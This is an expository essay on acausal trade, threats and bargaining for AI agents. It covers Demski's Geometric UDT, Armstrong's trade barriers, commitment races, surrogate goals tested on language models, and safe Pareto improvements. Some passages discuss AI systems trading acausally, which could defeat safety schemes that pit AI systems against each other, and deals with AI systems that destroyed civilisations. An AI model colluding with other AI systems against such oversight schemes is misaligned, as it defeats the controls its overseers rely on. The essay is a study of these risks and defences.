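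Demski's *Geometric UDT* uses this solution inside a single agent. The parties are the hypotheses that an updateless AI has about what people value, and the default is the policy an updating agent would follow, under which a hypothesis gets more control as the evidence for it grows. The AI then picks the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains:

(EU₁ under the policy − EU₁ under the default) × (EU₂ under the policy − EU₂ under the default) × …

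EU₁ is a policy's expected utility under the first hypothesis, EU₂ is its expected utility under the second, and so on. Demski wanted to prevent the outcome in his puppies and rainbows example, where an updateless AI with nosy hypotheses made rainbows no matter what it learned about people.

Suppose the prior probability is 0.1 that people value puppies and 0.9 that they value rainbows, and both hypotheses are nosy with k = 1. An ordinary updateless AI compares 0.9 × 150 = 135 for making rainbows everywhere with 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 100 = 100 for the swap, so it makes only rainbows, even if people turn out to value puppies. Demski's proposal rules out that policy because it gives the puppy hypothesis 0 when the default would give it 50, so the AI makes the swap.

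Demski also considers using each hypothesis's probability as an exponent on its gain, which gives likely hypotheses more weight in the bargaining as well as in the default. With exponents of 0.1 and 0.9, P makes only rainbows, while R uses 65 per cent of its capacity for puppies and the rest for rainbows. The puppy hypothesis gets 65 and the rainbow hypothesis 117.5. The less likely hypothesis does worse than in the swap but better than under the default.

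In Demski's original example, there is nothing to trade. Puppies are equally easy to make in both worlds, and so are rainbows, so more of one always means less of the other at the same rate. No policy improves on the default for both hypotheses, and the AI follows the evidence. Only the choice of default protects the puppy hypothesis.

The chosen policy is Pareto-optimal, which means that no other policy is better for one hypothesis without being worse for another. Such a policy also maximises expected utility for some set of weights on the hypotheses, which Demski calls a fair prior, but usually not for the AI's actual probabilities, which he calls an honest prior. The swap is best for any weight on puppies between 1/3 and 2/3, while the AI's actual probability was 0.1. His AI is still updateless and still maximises an expected utility, but it deliberately uses the fair prior instead of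 the honest one.

The rule breaks down if two hypotheses are exact opposites. Suppose there is a third hypothesis, that people hate puppies exactly as much as they love them under the first. Any gain for one is an equal loss for the other, so a policy that leaves neither worse off gives both a gain of zero. Suppose the AI then finds some unused land in R where it could make 20 more rainbows without affecting the number of puppies. This would be a clear improvement, but the product of gains is 0 × 0 × 20 = 0, the same as for doing nothing new, so the rule gives the AI no reason to use the land.

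Demski acknowledges this and adds that if the hypotheses are so varied that each has an exact opposite, no policy improves on the default under all of them. He expects this to be common when an AI gets its hypotheses from machine learning. He suggests that the policy might need to be Pareto-optimal only for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it very probably includes what people really value. Whoever chose the coalition would already need a fairly good idea of human values, which the AI was supposed to find out.

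A commenter found a smaller flaw. If a policy makes two hypotheses worse off, both gains are negative and their product is positive. An AI that made nothing in either world would score −50 × −50 = 2,500, the same as the swap. The designer can fix this by ruling out any policy that leaves a hypothesis below its default, as Nash's solution already does.

### Partners that might never have existed

A default policy specifies what each party gets without a deal, but a party that never existed wouldn't get or give anything. Whether an agent should honour deals with such parties is controversial. On one side, Armstrong argues that insurance against never existing always comes too late. In another part of *Acausal trade*, he describes how agents on each side would behave.

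Suppose two agents each exist independently with probability q. Either can raise the other's utility by x by giving up x²/2 of its own, so each further unit of help requires a larger sacrifice than the last. Armstrong first imagines "waiting souls", who negotiate before the universe begins, when no one knows which agents will exist. They agree that each agent will help until the helper would lose as much from one more unit as the other would gain, which is at x = 1. "Existing souls" care about a deal only if they exist. Such an agent knows that it exists but not whether its partner does, so it helps only up to x = q.

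Armstrong models existing souls by multiplying each agent's utility by 1 if the agent exists at some point and by 0 if it never does. This is a restricted utility function with a constant score of c = 0, where f is the event that the agent exists. We can judge both deals by both standards. With q = 0.5, each agent's average gain is:

| | Help given | Gain if every world counts | Gain if only worlds where the agent exists count |
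|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting souls | 1 | 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 − 0.5) = 0 |
| Existing souls | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.1875 | 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.5 − 0.125) = 0.0625 |

Each deal is better by the standard of the agents who would make it. The difference is larger if a coin decides which one of the two agents will ever exist. Waiting souls still give 1 unit of help and gain 0.25 if every world counts. Existing souls give nothing, because in every world they count, the other agent doesn't exist to help them in return.

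The table also illustrates what Armstrong calls the double decrease. A less likely partner is less likely to reciprocate, and since both parties reason this way, each also offers less. An agent that knows it exists gains q × q − q²/2 = q²/2 from the existing souls' deal, which is 0.5 if the partner is certain to exist but only 0.125 if the partner's chance of existing is one half. Armstrong expects the decrease to be worse with a third type of agent, which treats "no trade" as the default and joins only if it can see an actual gain for itself.

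Some people who favour trade with possible partners also give practical reasons for it. An agent that doesn't first check who exists has more partners to choose from, so it can hold out for better terms. Some of those partners will be afraid of ending up with nothing, and will offer generous terms for protection against that. But the agent will often use resources on a partner who turns out not to exist, so the deal has to compensate it for this risk, much as the 10,000-dollar prize does in counterfactual mugging.

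But a party that wants insurance may itself prefer partners who exist. A deal that is excellent on average but usually delivers nothing does little to protect it from bad outcomes. One much-debated proposal is mutual insurance between civilisations that might be destroyed by AI systems they build. A civilisation that survived would use perhaps a millionth of its resources to trade with the AI systems that destroyed others. In return, those systems would leave a trillionth of what they had taken to the people they would otherwise have killed. The resources offered would still cover this even if only one civilisation in a thousand survived and trading reduced their value by another factor of a thousand. Critics reply that similar civilisations may fail for the same reasons, which would weaken the insurance, and that other bidders might offer the AI systems more.

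Others doubt that trading with a merely possible partner makes sense. In a discussion of trade between counterfactual agents, a sceptic asked how anyone could trade with a figment of their own imagination. One answer was that if there are many real worlds, the imagined partner stands for actual people in some of them. The other was that imagining such a partner may just be a manageable rule for dealing with real people. For example, someone might help a friend because the friend would have done the same for them. The imagined friend doesn't exist, but the better the helper knows the real friend, the more likely that friend is to help when the helper needs it.

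Both answers depend on partners that really exist somewhere, so neither helps the waiting souls, who also make deals with agents that exist nowhere. In his introduction to *Acausal trade*, Armstrong says he excludes such deals because they could radically change acausal trade, perhaps reducing it to every agent maximising the same joint utility function. This possibility gives a designer who wants an AI to keep its own goals another reason to define f as the agent existing at some time.

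### A barrier against trade

Choosing f in this way doesn't stop the agent from trading with others who exist at the same time. A designer might want to stop that too, for instance if a safety scheme relies on several AI systems working against each other. *Acausal trade barriers* proposes doing so by changing the utility function.

Clippy values paperclips and Stapley values staples. They have no causal contact and are identical except for their locations and what they value. Each can cooperate by making 10 of the items the other values, or defect by making 1 of the items it values itself. Because they reason identically, they will either both cooperate or both defect. Each gets 10 of the items it values if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so they cooperate.

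Now let X be an event that switches Clippy on and is almost certain to happen. If it doesn't happen, nobody ever switches Clippy on. Let p be the number of paperclips, and replace it in Clippy's utility function with

p′ = p − E(p | not-X).

The second term, the expected number of paperclips if X fails, depends on what Stapley does, so it isn't a constant. If both agents are cooperators, Stapley makes 10 paperclips even in the unlikely worlds where X fails, since it can't tell that Clippy is missing. So p′ is about 10 − 10 = 0. If both are defectors, Clippy makes 1 paperclip when it is switched on, and nobody makes any when it isn't, so p′ is 1 − 0 = 1. Clippy now prefers defection. Stapley does too if its utility function is changed in the same way, and the trade stops.

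The expected value of p′ makes it clearer why this works:

E(p′) = E(p) − E(p | not-X)

= P(X) × E(p | X) + P(not-X) × E(p | not-X) − E(p | not-X)

= P(X) × [E(p | X) − E(p | not-X)].

Clippy therefore maximises the difference between the number of paperclips when it has been switched on and the number when it hasn't. Stapley's help is the same in both cases, so it cancels out.

By contrast, an agent that ignored the not-X worlds would still trade, because Stapley's paperclips arrive in worlds it counts. If X is the condition f and the score outside it is a constant 0, the agent's expected utility is P(X) × E(p | X), which is about 10 for cooperation and 1 for defection. One commenter wondered whether the proposal should have multiplied the subtracted term by P(not-X). That would have produced this restricted function, and the barrier wouldn't have worked.

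The barrier works because Clippy does care about the not-X worlds and wants them to contain as few paperclips as possible. In the terms of the last section, p′ behaves like nosy values with k = −1. Suppose P(X) is 0.999 and somebody offers to destroy 2 paperclips in the not-X worlds if Clippy gives up 1 in the X worlds. The original p would fall by 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 2 = 1.001 on average, but p′ rises by 0.999 × (2 − 1) = 0.999, so Clippy accepts. If V measured human welfare instead of paperclips, the same change would give the agent a reason to want people to be miserable in worlds where nobody had switched it on.

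Clippy can't do anything in worlds where nobody has switched it on, so it would need a partner who can tell whether it is on. A commenter raised such partners as an objection to the barrier. A partner who made 10 paperclips only if Clippy was on would give it a p′ of 10 − 0 = 10, and Clippy would trade again. Another commenter asked whether the partner could also tell that Clippy's utility function was p′ instead of p. The reply was that the partner could estimate how likely this was, as parties must in any acausal trade.

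Armstrong (2019), in *"Fully" acausal trade*, says that his way of breaking trade works against a copy in the next universe but not against one in the next room, because agents in neighbouring rooms will interact after they have made their decisions. Presumably a neighbour can then find out whether Clippy was ever on and reward Clippy only if it was.

Other commenters thought the result was trivial. The designer had changed the payoffs from 10 and 1 to 0 and 1, they said, so naturally the agents stopped cooperating. The reply was that the designer doesn't subtract the 10 by hand. The formula removes whatever the agent gains from trade and keeps what it achieves directly, so the designer doesn't need to know how large the gain is. This seems right, though it has only been worked out for two agents in a perfectly symmetrical situation. One commenter expected real agents to need different resources,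 leaving one with more for improving itself.

Several objections concerned the definition of X. The designer has to define the event that creates the agent, rather than which agent counts as "I". A button labelled "release AI" could fail, for example, but the proposal needs a rare failure of this kind because it gives the not-X worlds a definite meaning. Another objection was that an agent that values only what happens while it exists might not care what happens after its death. This doesn't apply here, because X remains true after the agent is destroyed. A third was that the agent might replace everyone else who makes paperclips with its own subagents, to increase its share of the total. The formula seems to avoid this too. The other makers would still be at work in the worlds where nobody switched Clippy on, so replacing them elsewhere wouldn't lower E(p | not-X).

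A commenter also asked how Clippy now differs from an agent that follows causal decision theory, which wouldn't have traded even without the barrier. One difference is that a causal agent may rewrite itself to profit from people who predict its behaviour. The barrier changes what the agent wants but not its decision theory, so the designer could combine the barrier with a decision theory that the agent has no reason to abandon.

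Local values are a less spiteful way to stop trade with excluded worlds, because they give those worlds no weight, positive or negative. They don't stop trade within an f-world, because they cover everything that happens in it, including in distant places that other parties control. To stop that trade too, the designer would have to limit V to the agent's own surroundings, which would make the agent indifferent to any harm it caused further away.

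### Finding a partner

An agent that wants to trade acausally has to know whom to trade with and what they want. LessWrong's *Acausal trade* notes that the parties can't rely on reputation, retaliation or outside enforcement. Unless someone tells them about each other, they have to infer that a suitable partner might exist from their general knowledge of the world and the kinds of agents it might contain.

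Sceptics think this is far too little. One imagined a distant civilisation that gives money to a person's favourite charity if that person puts an apple in a certain place. For every civilisation like this, there might be another that wants the place kept clear of apples. Nobody can tell which kind is more common, because there are vastly more possible civilisations than anyone could examine. Another sceptic compared this to Pascal's wager, the argument for believing in God because the reward would be infinite. The wager has the same problem, because other possible gods might reward different beliefs.

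The mutual insurance proposal has a version of this problem. A surviving civilisation has to work out which others really existed and died, and which AI systems destroyed them. If this takes N bits it doesn't have, it has to divide its payment among 2^N equally plausible candidates. Twenty missing bits reduce what each candidate can expect by a factor of about a million. A defender replied that the AI systems are equally ignorant. If they can't tell whether they are in the real world or in a simulation run by the survivors, any of them might accept an offer made inside a simulation. The two sides disagreed about what probability such a system should assign to being in a simulation, and each offered to bet 100 dollars that independent judges would take its side.

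Partners who resemble the agent are easier to model. *ECL potential objections and FAQ* defends evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), the idea that people should cooperate with distant civilisations that reason as they do. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* finds no principled distinction between ECL and acausal trade. The argument for ECL combines two fairly common views, that the universe is very large and that people should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against a near-twin. Near-twins seldom meet in such dilemmas on Earth, but a large enough universe contains many of them. The FAQ adds that being updateless arguably helps, because it makes the parties' situations more symmetrical. A party in P and a party in R have different resources, but before either knows which world it is in, they face the same choice of policy.

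Similarity makes it easier to predict whether a partner will cooperate, but not what it wants. A commenter on the FAQ gave an example of how much this matters. Suppose someone gives a 10 per cent chance to the view that their choices have acausal influence. The expected value of an act could be anything from −5 × 10^50 to 10^51 if that view is right, and is 10^20 if it is wrong. The overall expected value is therefore somewhere between about −5 × 10^49 and 10^50, so a 10 per cent chance of acausal influence is enough to make the person unsure whether the act is good or bad.

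Armstrong's *Acausal trade* lists features that make a utility function easier to trade with. Simple or popular functions are easier because distant parties are more likely to think of them. Trade is also easier when values don't compete. For example, an agent that likes staples and one that likes green things can both make green staples, giving up almost nothing. An agent that wants as many happy people as possible is easy to help from far away, because any additional happy person counts, but one that wants high average happiness is much harder to help, because extra people might lower the average. Some goals also require contact, so an agent that wants a network whose members all know one another's names gains nothing from a second network in another universe.

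By these standards, many restricted utility functions are poor candidates for trade. A distant party would have to guess f as well as V, and f may be something as particular as a hidden device holding up a button on one day. The party might still help the agent by accident while trying to help everyone who held V, but the agent would then have no reason to do anything in return, because the help would come anyway. A designer shouldn't rely on f being hard to guess if the agent could meet copies of itself, which would know its f exactly.

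Parties may also have different ideas of a fair deal. Armstrong expects the agents that accept the widest range of terms to belong to the largest trading networks, although they will probably gain less from each partner. Agents whose values directly oppose someone else's have the worst prospects. Others may have nothing to offer them except to stop promoting the opposite of what they want. Whether that offer is a trade or a threat depends on what the others would have done by default.

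## Working out which acausal threats can move the agent

Suppose the neighbour in the stay-at-home world will let the boy eat only if she expects the trustee, in the world where the boy enrols, to do something she wants. She may be offering to feed a boy who would otherwise go hungry, or threatening to take food he already has. Even if the trustee would accept the offer, he may do better to ignore the threat, so he needs a way to tell which he faces.

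### Baselines

A threat leaves the target worse off than some baseline unless it complies, while a trade leaves both parties better off than the baseline. The default policy from the last section won't do as the baseline here, because a threatener makes the outcome without agreement bad on purpose. A better choice is what the other party would do if it had no hope of influencing the target. Suppose the neighbour wants something that would cost the trustee 3 units of V, and the boy's hunger would be a harm of 10:

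| What the neighbour would do anyway | Baseline | If the trustee pays | Change | Kind of deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the boy hungry | −10 | −3 | +7 | Trade |
| Leave his food alone | 0 | −3 | −3 | Threat |

In both cases, once the neighbour has settled on her policy, the trustee must choose between losing 3 and losing 10. The cases differ in whether she would have had such a policy if she had expected him to refuse.

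People can disagree about the baseline even when they agree on the facts. Suppose a baker has baked a loaf and will throw it away unless a customer pays for it. Once the loaf is baked, he might as well give it to the customer if nobody could pay him, so withholding it looks like a threat. But if the comparison starts before the baking, he is simply selling bread, because he wouldn't have baked a loaf he knew nobody would pay for.

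Threats are even harder to tell apart from trades in acausal dealings, because the target can't observe what the other party would have done without a deal and has to infer it. The other party also has a reason to become the sort of agent that does harm by default, since it could then present its demands as offers to stop. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* warns that distinguishing threats from mutually beneficial trade is quite difficult. Any defence that treats the two differently has to deal with this problem.

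### Where the harm would fall

To find what it would cost an agent to refuse a threat, multiply the size of the harm by the probability that it falls in each kind of world and by the weight the agent gives that kind. An f-world has a weight of 1 here, and an excluded world has the effective weight that V gives it, which is 0 for local values. With a demand that costs 3 in the f-worlds and a harm of 10, the results are:

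| Where the harm would fall | Weight on excluded worlds | Cost of refusing | An agent that merely compares costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded worlds | 0 | 0 × 10 = 0 | Refuses |
| Excluded worlds | 0.5 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | Pays |
| f-worlds with probability 0.2, otherwise excluded worlds | 0 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | Refuses |
| f-worlds with probability 0.2, otherwise excluded worlds | 0.5 | 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 = 6 | Pays |

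If the harm falls only in excluded worlds, the agent gives in when those worlds have a weight above 0.3. If the agent has local values, it gives in when the harm has more than a 0.3 chance of reaching the f-worlds. A threatener could raise that chance, for example, by simulating a hungry boy on a computer in an f-world, where his suffering could count even for an agent with local values.

A threatener can also choose in which worlds the agent must give something up. Like the dealer with the bad bet, it could make an updateless agent with local values give up everything it owns in the excluded worlds by threatening a loss of only 0.01 in the f-worlds.

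Restricting an agent to f-worlds protects it from threats against the excluded worlds, but also exposes it more to threats against f-worlds when f is improbable. Suppose f has a probability of 0.01, and the agent must decide whether to give in before it learns whether f holds. Giving in means a loss of 3 in every world, while refusing means a loss of 10 only in f-worlds. For an unrestricted agent with local values, the expected loss is 3 from giving in and 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 from refusing, so it refuses. A restricted agent counts the loss from giving in only where f holds, which reduces it to 0.01 × 3 = 0.03. Its expected loss from refusing is still 0.1, so it gives in. The shutdown design with the hidden device would be especially easy to threaten in this way, because the device acts so rarely.

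### The threatener's motive

An agent that merely compares costs takes the threat as given. But carrying out a threat usually costs something, so a threatener has no motive to adopt the policy if it expects the target to refuse. Suppose the payment is worth 3 to the threatener and doing the harm costs it 1. If the target pays with probability q, the threat is worth

3q − (1 − q) = 4q − 1,

which is positive only if q is above 0.25.

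A target can take this into account when it chooses its policy. Let m be the share of threateners that would do the harm even to a target they expected to refuse, and suppose that every threatener makes demands of a target that pays. A target that pays then loses 3 per threatener. If the harm has a weight of 0.5, a target that refuses loses an average of 5m per threatener, so refusing is the better policy when m is below 0.6. If the harm has full weight, refusing is better when m is below 0.3. If it has no weight, refusing is better whatever m is.

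The calculation is the same whether a threatener would still do the harm because it committed itself earlier or because it would have done the harm anyway. So a target that can estimate m can choose its policy without working out whether each demand is a threat or a trade, although it would do even better if it could tell.

Refusal removes the motive for a threat only if the threatener predicts it. Likewise, restricted caring removes the motive only if the threatener knows that the target gives the excluded worlds no weight. As Baumann points out, the threats an agent faces depend on what others believe about its utility function. If the neighbour wrongly thinks that the trustee has nosy values, she may take the boy's food. The boy would then go hungry, even though the trustee would lose nothing by his own standard.

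Poor information in the other direction, about what is being demanded, can also lead to conflict. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky 2022) analyses a game in which one player claims resources and another, who observes the claim imperfectly, accepts or contests it. Conflict sometimes occurs even when both know each other's preferences, and the risk is greater when the observation is noisier. The target of an acausal threat is in a similar position because it has to infer the demand, though the game doesn't model such threats. The target might even give in but hand over the wrong thing.

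### Commitment races

A threatener may also commit itself before considering what the target will do. If it thinks that more than a quarter of targets give in, it can decide to threaten all of them and harm those that refuse. A particular target's refusal then comes too late to change that decision.

Both sides can reason like this, which leads to a commitment race, where each tries to fix its own demand before the other's can influence it. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives an example in its 2026 research agenda. Two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource, but each can verify the other's commitment only after a delay, so both may commit before either finds out that the demands are incompatible. Promising to back down if the other side has already committed doesn't necessarily help, because the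 other side could exploit the promise by demanding more.

The game of Chicken has the same structure. In a version from Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026), each player either dares or swerves. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. Each gets 3 if both swerve and −9 if both dare. A player who thinks the other will dare with probability p expects 5 − 14p from daring and 3 − 2p from swerving, so daring is better if p is below 1/6. If both players think p is below 1/6, both will dare and get −9.

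DiGiovanni (2023) argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that updateless reasoning doesn't stop the race to commit, even though an updateless agent has no need to hurry. It could prevent commitments that were foolish even by the agent's own lights. But two updateless agents will each avoid using information that weakens their bargaining position, such as what the other demands. They are then playing Chicken simultaneously, and they may have different prior beliefs about who will swerve.

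A target with a firm policy of refusal can't be sure that the threatener will adapt to it. The target made its policy firm by ignoring the threatener's commitments, and the threatener might do the same. Being able to read each other's reasoning doesn't remove this uncertainty. *Factors of extortion scenarios* reported that the worse predictor may have the advantage, and *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that transparency can make aggressive commitments more credible as well as cooperative ones.

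### Refusing while still caring

An agent can resist threats against the excluded worlds and still care about them, by keeping V and adopting a policy of not paying. If threateners predict this policy before they commit, they have no reason to threaten the agent. The agent also keeps its other reasons to help people in those worlds, so the trustee could refuse to pay the neighbour and still stock the pantry.

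The agent can sometimes give in without making the threat worthwhile. With the numbers above, if it gave in with probability 0.2, the threat would be worth 4 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.2 to the threatener. A related proposal is to accept fair demands and refuse unfair ones more often the more unfair they are. DiGiovanni objects that this solves the whole problem only if the other parties do the same, and that they may reason differently even if they share a decision theory, for example because they have met different kinds of opponents or have different expectations of how others will behave.

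By refusing, the agent also loses some trades. If the neighbour really is selling food to a boy who would otherwise go hungry, a trustee who gives the boy's hunger full weight loses 7 units by turning her down. If he pays with a probability of 0.2, he still loses 5.6 units on average. An agent that uses restricted caring with local values loses more trades, because it gives up every trade whose only benefit is in the excluded worlds, including those that nobody could mistake for threats.

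Both defences are what Baumann calls "threatener-hostile", because they make threats less profitable. Threateners may therefore punish agents that adopt these defences, to discourage others. The essay doesn't present this as a decisive objection, but it is a reason to look for defences that leave threateners no worse off.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal gives threateners something harmless to threaten. In Baumann's example, Alice, who fears death threats, comes to care strongly about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. A threatener can then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. Alice may still give in, but if she refuses, the threatener makes the sphere and she survives.

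*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a business version. Alice threatens to spend 100 dollars on advertisements against Bob's business unless his AI agent gives up a market. Bob makes the agent care as much about Alice burning 100 dollars as about the advertisements. Burning the money costs Alice the same but doesn't harm Bob.

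Suppose that the agent gives in 70 per cent of the time, that giving in costs Bob 3 and that the advertisements would cost him 10. Once Alice has made the threat, Bob's expected loss is

0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.1 with the advertisements, and

0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.1 with the burned money.

If Alice gains 3 from a payment and loses 1 by carrying out either threat, she expects 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.8 in both cases. She therefore has no reason to punish Bob for the change or to stop threatening him. Surrogate goals remove the damage from threats that fail, but they don't reduce the payments.

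A surrogate goal works only if the threatener believes that the agent cares about it, and prefers the surrogate threat or at least doesn't mind using it. If both threats cost Alice the same, she may still choose the advertisement threat. Bob could make the agent slightly less willing to give in to that threat, but if Alice hadn't noticed the surrogate goal, this would change how the agent responds to ordinary threats. Threateners may also have different private costs, such as damage to their reputation. These make it hard to attract threats to the surrogate goal without making threats in general more or less profitable, so Baumann's *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models them.

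It is harder to make an acausal threatener believe that an agent has a surrogate goal. A distant threatener could hardly guess from general principles that Alice dislikes platinum spheres of one particular size, though it might find out if it could simulate her faithfully. The surrogate goal must also concern a world the agent cares about. Threatening to burn money in a world that an agent with local values doesn't care about would have no effect.

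Another problem with changing values in this way is that once Alice cares about the sphere, she has a reason to protect it with another surrogate goal, or to stop caring about it so that nobody can use it against her. Baumann suggests she could also come to value keeping her new goals, though it isn't clear how to do this well. An updateless agent can avoid the problem by keeping its old values and adopting a policy of responding to certain threats as if it had the new ones.

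Oesterheld and colleagues tested four ways of giving language models a surrogate goal, using 101 scenarios that each had an ordinary threat and an equally costly surrogate threat. One was a simple instruction, and another was further training on the responses the model had given to ordinary threats. The other two were three-step methods in which the model detected a surrogate threat, translated it into an ordinary one and responded to the translation in a fresh context. One of these added training for the translation step. Further training and one of the three-step methods made the responses to the two kinds of threat match about equally well, and both did much better than the simple instruction. The three-step approach had the fewest side effects. The training experiments used GPT-3.5, an old model, so the ranking may not hold for newer ones. The tests also measured responses to threats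 the models read, whereas an agent has to infer an acausal threat.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how parties bargain that leave everyone at least as well off as before, however they would have bargained without the change. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) consider people who send representatives to play a game for them. They ask whether these people can change the representatives' goals and restrict their options so that everyone benefits, without predicting how the representatives will play.

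Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate one method by adding an option to Chicken. The second player may now concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player always does better by swerving, so conceding doesn't affect how they would normally play. Before the game, they agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on pieces of paper, and to let the result determine what they actually do. If the first writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", for instance, the second concedes and the first pays the second 3 units, which leaves them with 5 and 3. The payoffs change as follows:

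| What they write (first player, second player) | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the original plus 2.5. Halving every payoff and adding a constant doesn't change what a player prefers to do, so each should write down the move they would otherwise have made. The players can therefore agree to the change without agreeing on who would have swerved.

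Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine options per player. Letting players pay each other or destroy some of their own winnings made safe improvements considerably more common and larger than under earlier methods. Payments helped most, but tended to make it harder for players to agree on which improvement to adopt.

Players in different worlds can't sign an agreement or pay each other, so this method is hard to apply to acausal threats. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) uses a more suitable setting, where each player independently submits a program that can read the other's code. In one example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting. Slot 1 gives the first assistant 3 and the second 1, slot 2 gives them 1 and 3, and slot 3 gives each of them 1. If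 they choose different slots, they get nothing. A program that renegotiates first works out what both would have done without renegotiating. If they would have chosen different slots, it proposes a better outcome, such as slot 3, and accepts it if the other program proposes the same one.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, players have no reason to avoid a more flexible version of these programs. This version guarantees each player at least its worst payoff from any Pareto-optimal outcome. In the example, that payoff is 1, because the Pareto-optimal slots give each player either 3 or 1. A player doesn't risk a worse deal by being willing to fall back on this payoff, because the other player does no better under the fallback than by getting its own way completely.

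The main assumption is that other players won't punish a program for its willingness to renegotiate. The programs must also be able to read each other exactly, which is a demanding requirement for parties that may not even be sure the other exists. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that making conflict less harmful may tempt players to demand more. It therefore considers requiring each player to make the same demands as it would if the other had declined to take part. Simulating a war and accepting the result could be better for both sides than fighting one, but if the simulation made them demand more, the weaker side might prefer to refuse it.

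Safe improvements don't require anyone to tell threats from trades, so they keep the trades that a policy of refusal loses. But they preserve the threatener's bargaining power, so an agent that used to give in to threats will continue to do so. They would be most useful to an agent that has nosy values and can't be sure of deterring threats.

### Bargaining solutions that ignore the power to harm

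A party can also gain from its power to harm others even if nobody makes an explicit threat. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* explains that several standard bargaining solutions give people what they could get if everyone split into two coalitions and each coalition tried to maximise its own utility minus the other's. A coalition with that goal gains by harming the other whenever it loses less utility than the other does.

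One of these solutions, the CoCo value, is easy to work out for two parties that can make payments on a common scale. They split the largest total they could achieve equally between them, and then the loser of the contest pays the winner half the margin. Suppose a threatener can harm the target by 10 by giving up 1 itself, and both get 0 otherwise. The largest total is 0. In the contest, the threatener does the harm and wins by −1 − (−10) = 9, so the target owes it 4.5. If the harm falls in an excluded world that the target weights at 0.5, the margin is 4 and the target owes 2. If the target gives that world no weight, doing the harm would only set the threatener back by 1, so the target owes nothing.

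The series then presents the ROSE value, a solution meant to resist threats whatever the target cares about. Under the ROSE value, giving one player a button that only destroys the other player's utility changes neither player's payoff. The target in the example would therefore owe the threatener nothing even if it gave the harm full weight, and the two could still trade over other things.

But the rule may also take away payments that people think are fair. A baker with a finished loaf can hand it over or throw it away. Throwing it away looks like pressing a destructive button, so a critic calculated that the customer would owe him about a cent. The baker would do better to call the customer before buying the flour, when not baking would save him money. The parties therefore need to agree on when bargaining starts, as they also must to tell a threat from a trade.

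The ROSE value can also give several answers to the same bargaining problem, so the parties may have to bargain again over which one to use. It left one kind of conditional threat unsolved, and a more resistant successor was still unfinished when people discussed it. The ROSE value also protects a target only from parties that accept it or expect the target to act on it. A distant threatener committed to another rule would continue to make threats.

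### Protection or abandonment

An agent that cares about the excluded worlds might give up its nosy values in order to escape threats against them. Whether this is wise depends partly on what threateners know. Suppose the mother gives the boy's hunger in the stay-at-home world a weight of 0.5. We can judge three possible trustees by her values, for a demand of 3 and a harm of 10:

| Trustee | Threatener predicts his policy | Threatener knows only his values | Threatener committed itself without looking |
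|---|---|---|---|
| Shares her values and pays | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Shares her values but refuses | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Has local, restricted values | 0 | 0 | −5 |

The middle column gives the best argument for changing the trustee's values. A threatener that knows what he cares about, but not that he has resolved to refuse, will expect him to give up 3 to avoid losing 5, so it will threaten him and carry out the harm when he refuses. It has no reason to expect a trustee who really doesn't care about the excluded worlds to give in, and his refusal is easier to believe because he isn't tempted. If threats are the main danger to the boy, the mother may protect him best by choosing a trustee who is indifferent to him whenever he stays at home. Unlike Alice with her sphere, this trustee also has no obvious reason to change his values again.

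But he has stopped caring about the boy for every purpose, and most hunger has nothing to do with threats. He would no longer stock the pantry at home, which was worth 9 to the mother. Compared with a trustee who pays 3 whenever someone threatens the boy, he is better for her only if threats are more than three times as common as chances to stock a pantry. Compared with a trustee who cares but refuses, he is better for her only against threateners that know his values but not his policy. The last column is also worse for her than for him, because she counts the boy's hunger as −5 and he counts it as 0.

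Changing the agent's values may provoke an attack. Before the change, the agent still cares about the worlds it plans to exclude, so a threatener can try to deter it by threatening to do harm there if the change goes ahead. Baumann makes this point about threatener-hostile changes in general, and suggests adopting a surrogate goal first so that any punishment falls on that goal instead. A designer could build the agent with restricted values from the start, but threateners might then target the designer. For example, if the neighbour can predict which trustee the mother will choose, the neighbour can threaten to starve the boy unless the mother chooses one who pays.

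If the agent can make its policy predictable, it seems better to keep its unrestricted values and refuse threats, because it can then still help the otherwise excluded worlds when nobody is threatening them. Restricting its values has an advantage when distant parties can work out what it wants but not what it has resolved to do, and when it had little prospect of helping the excluded worlds anyway. The mother can't count on the second condition, because a trustee who cares about the boy can stock the pantry before anyone knows whether he will enrol.
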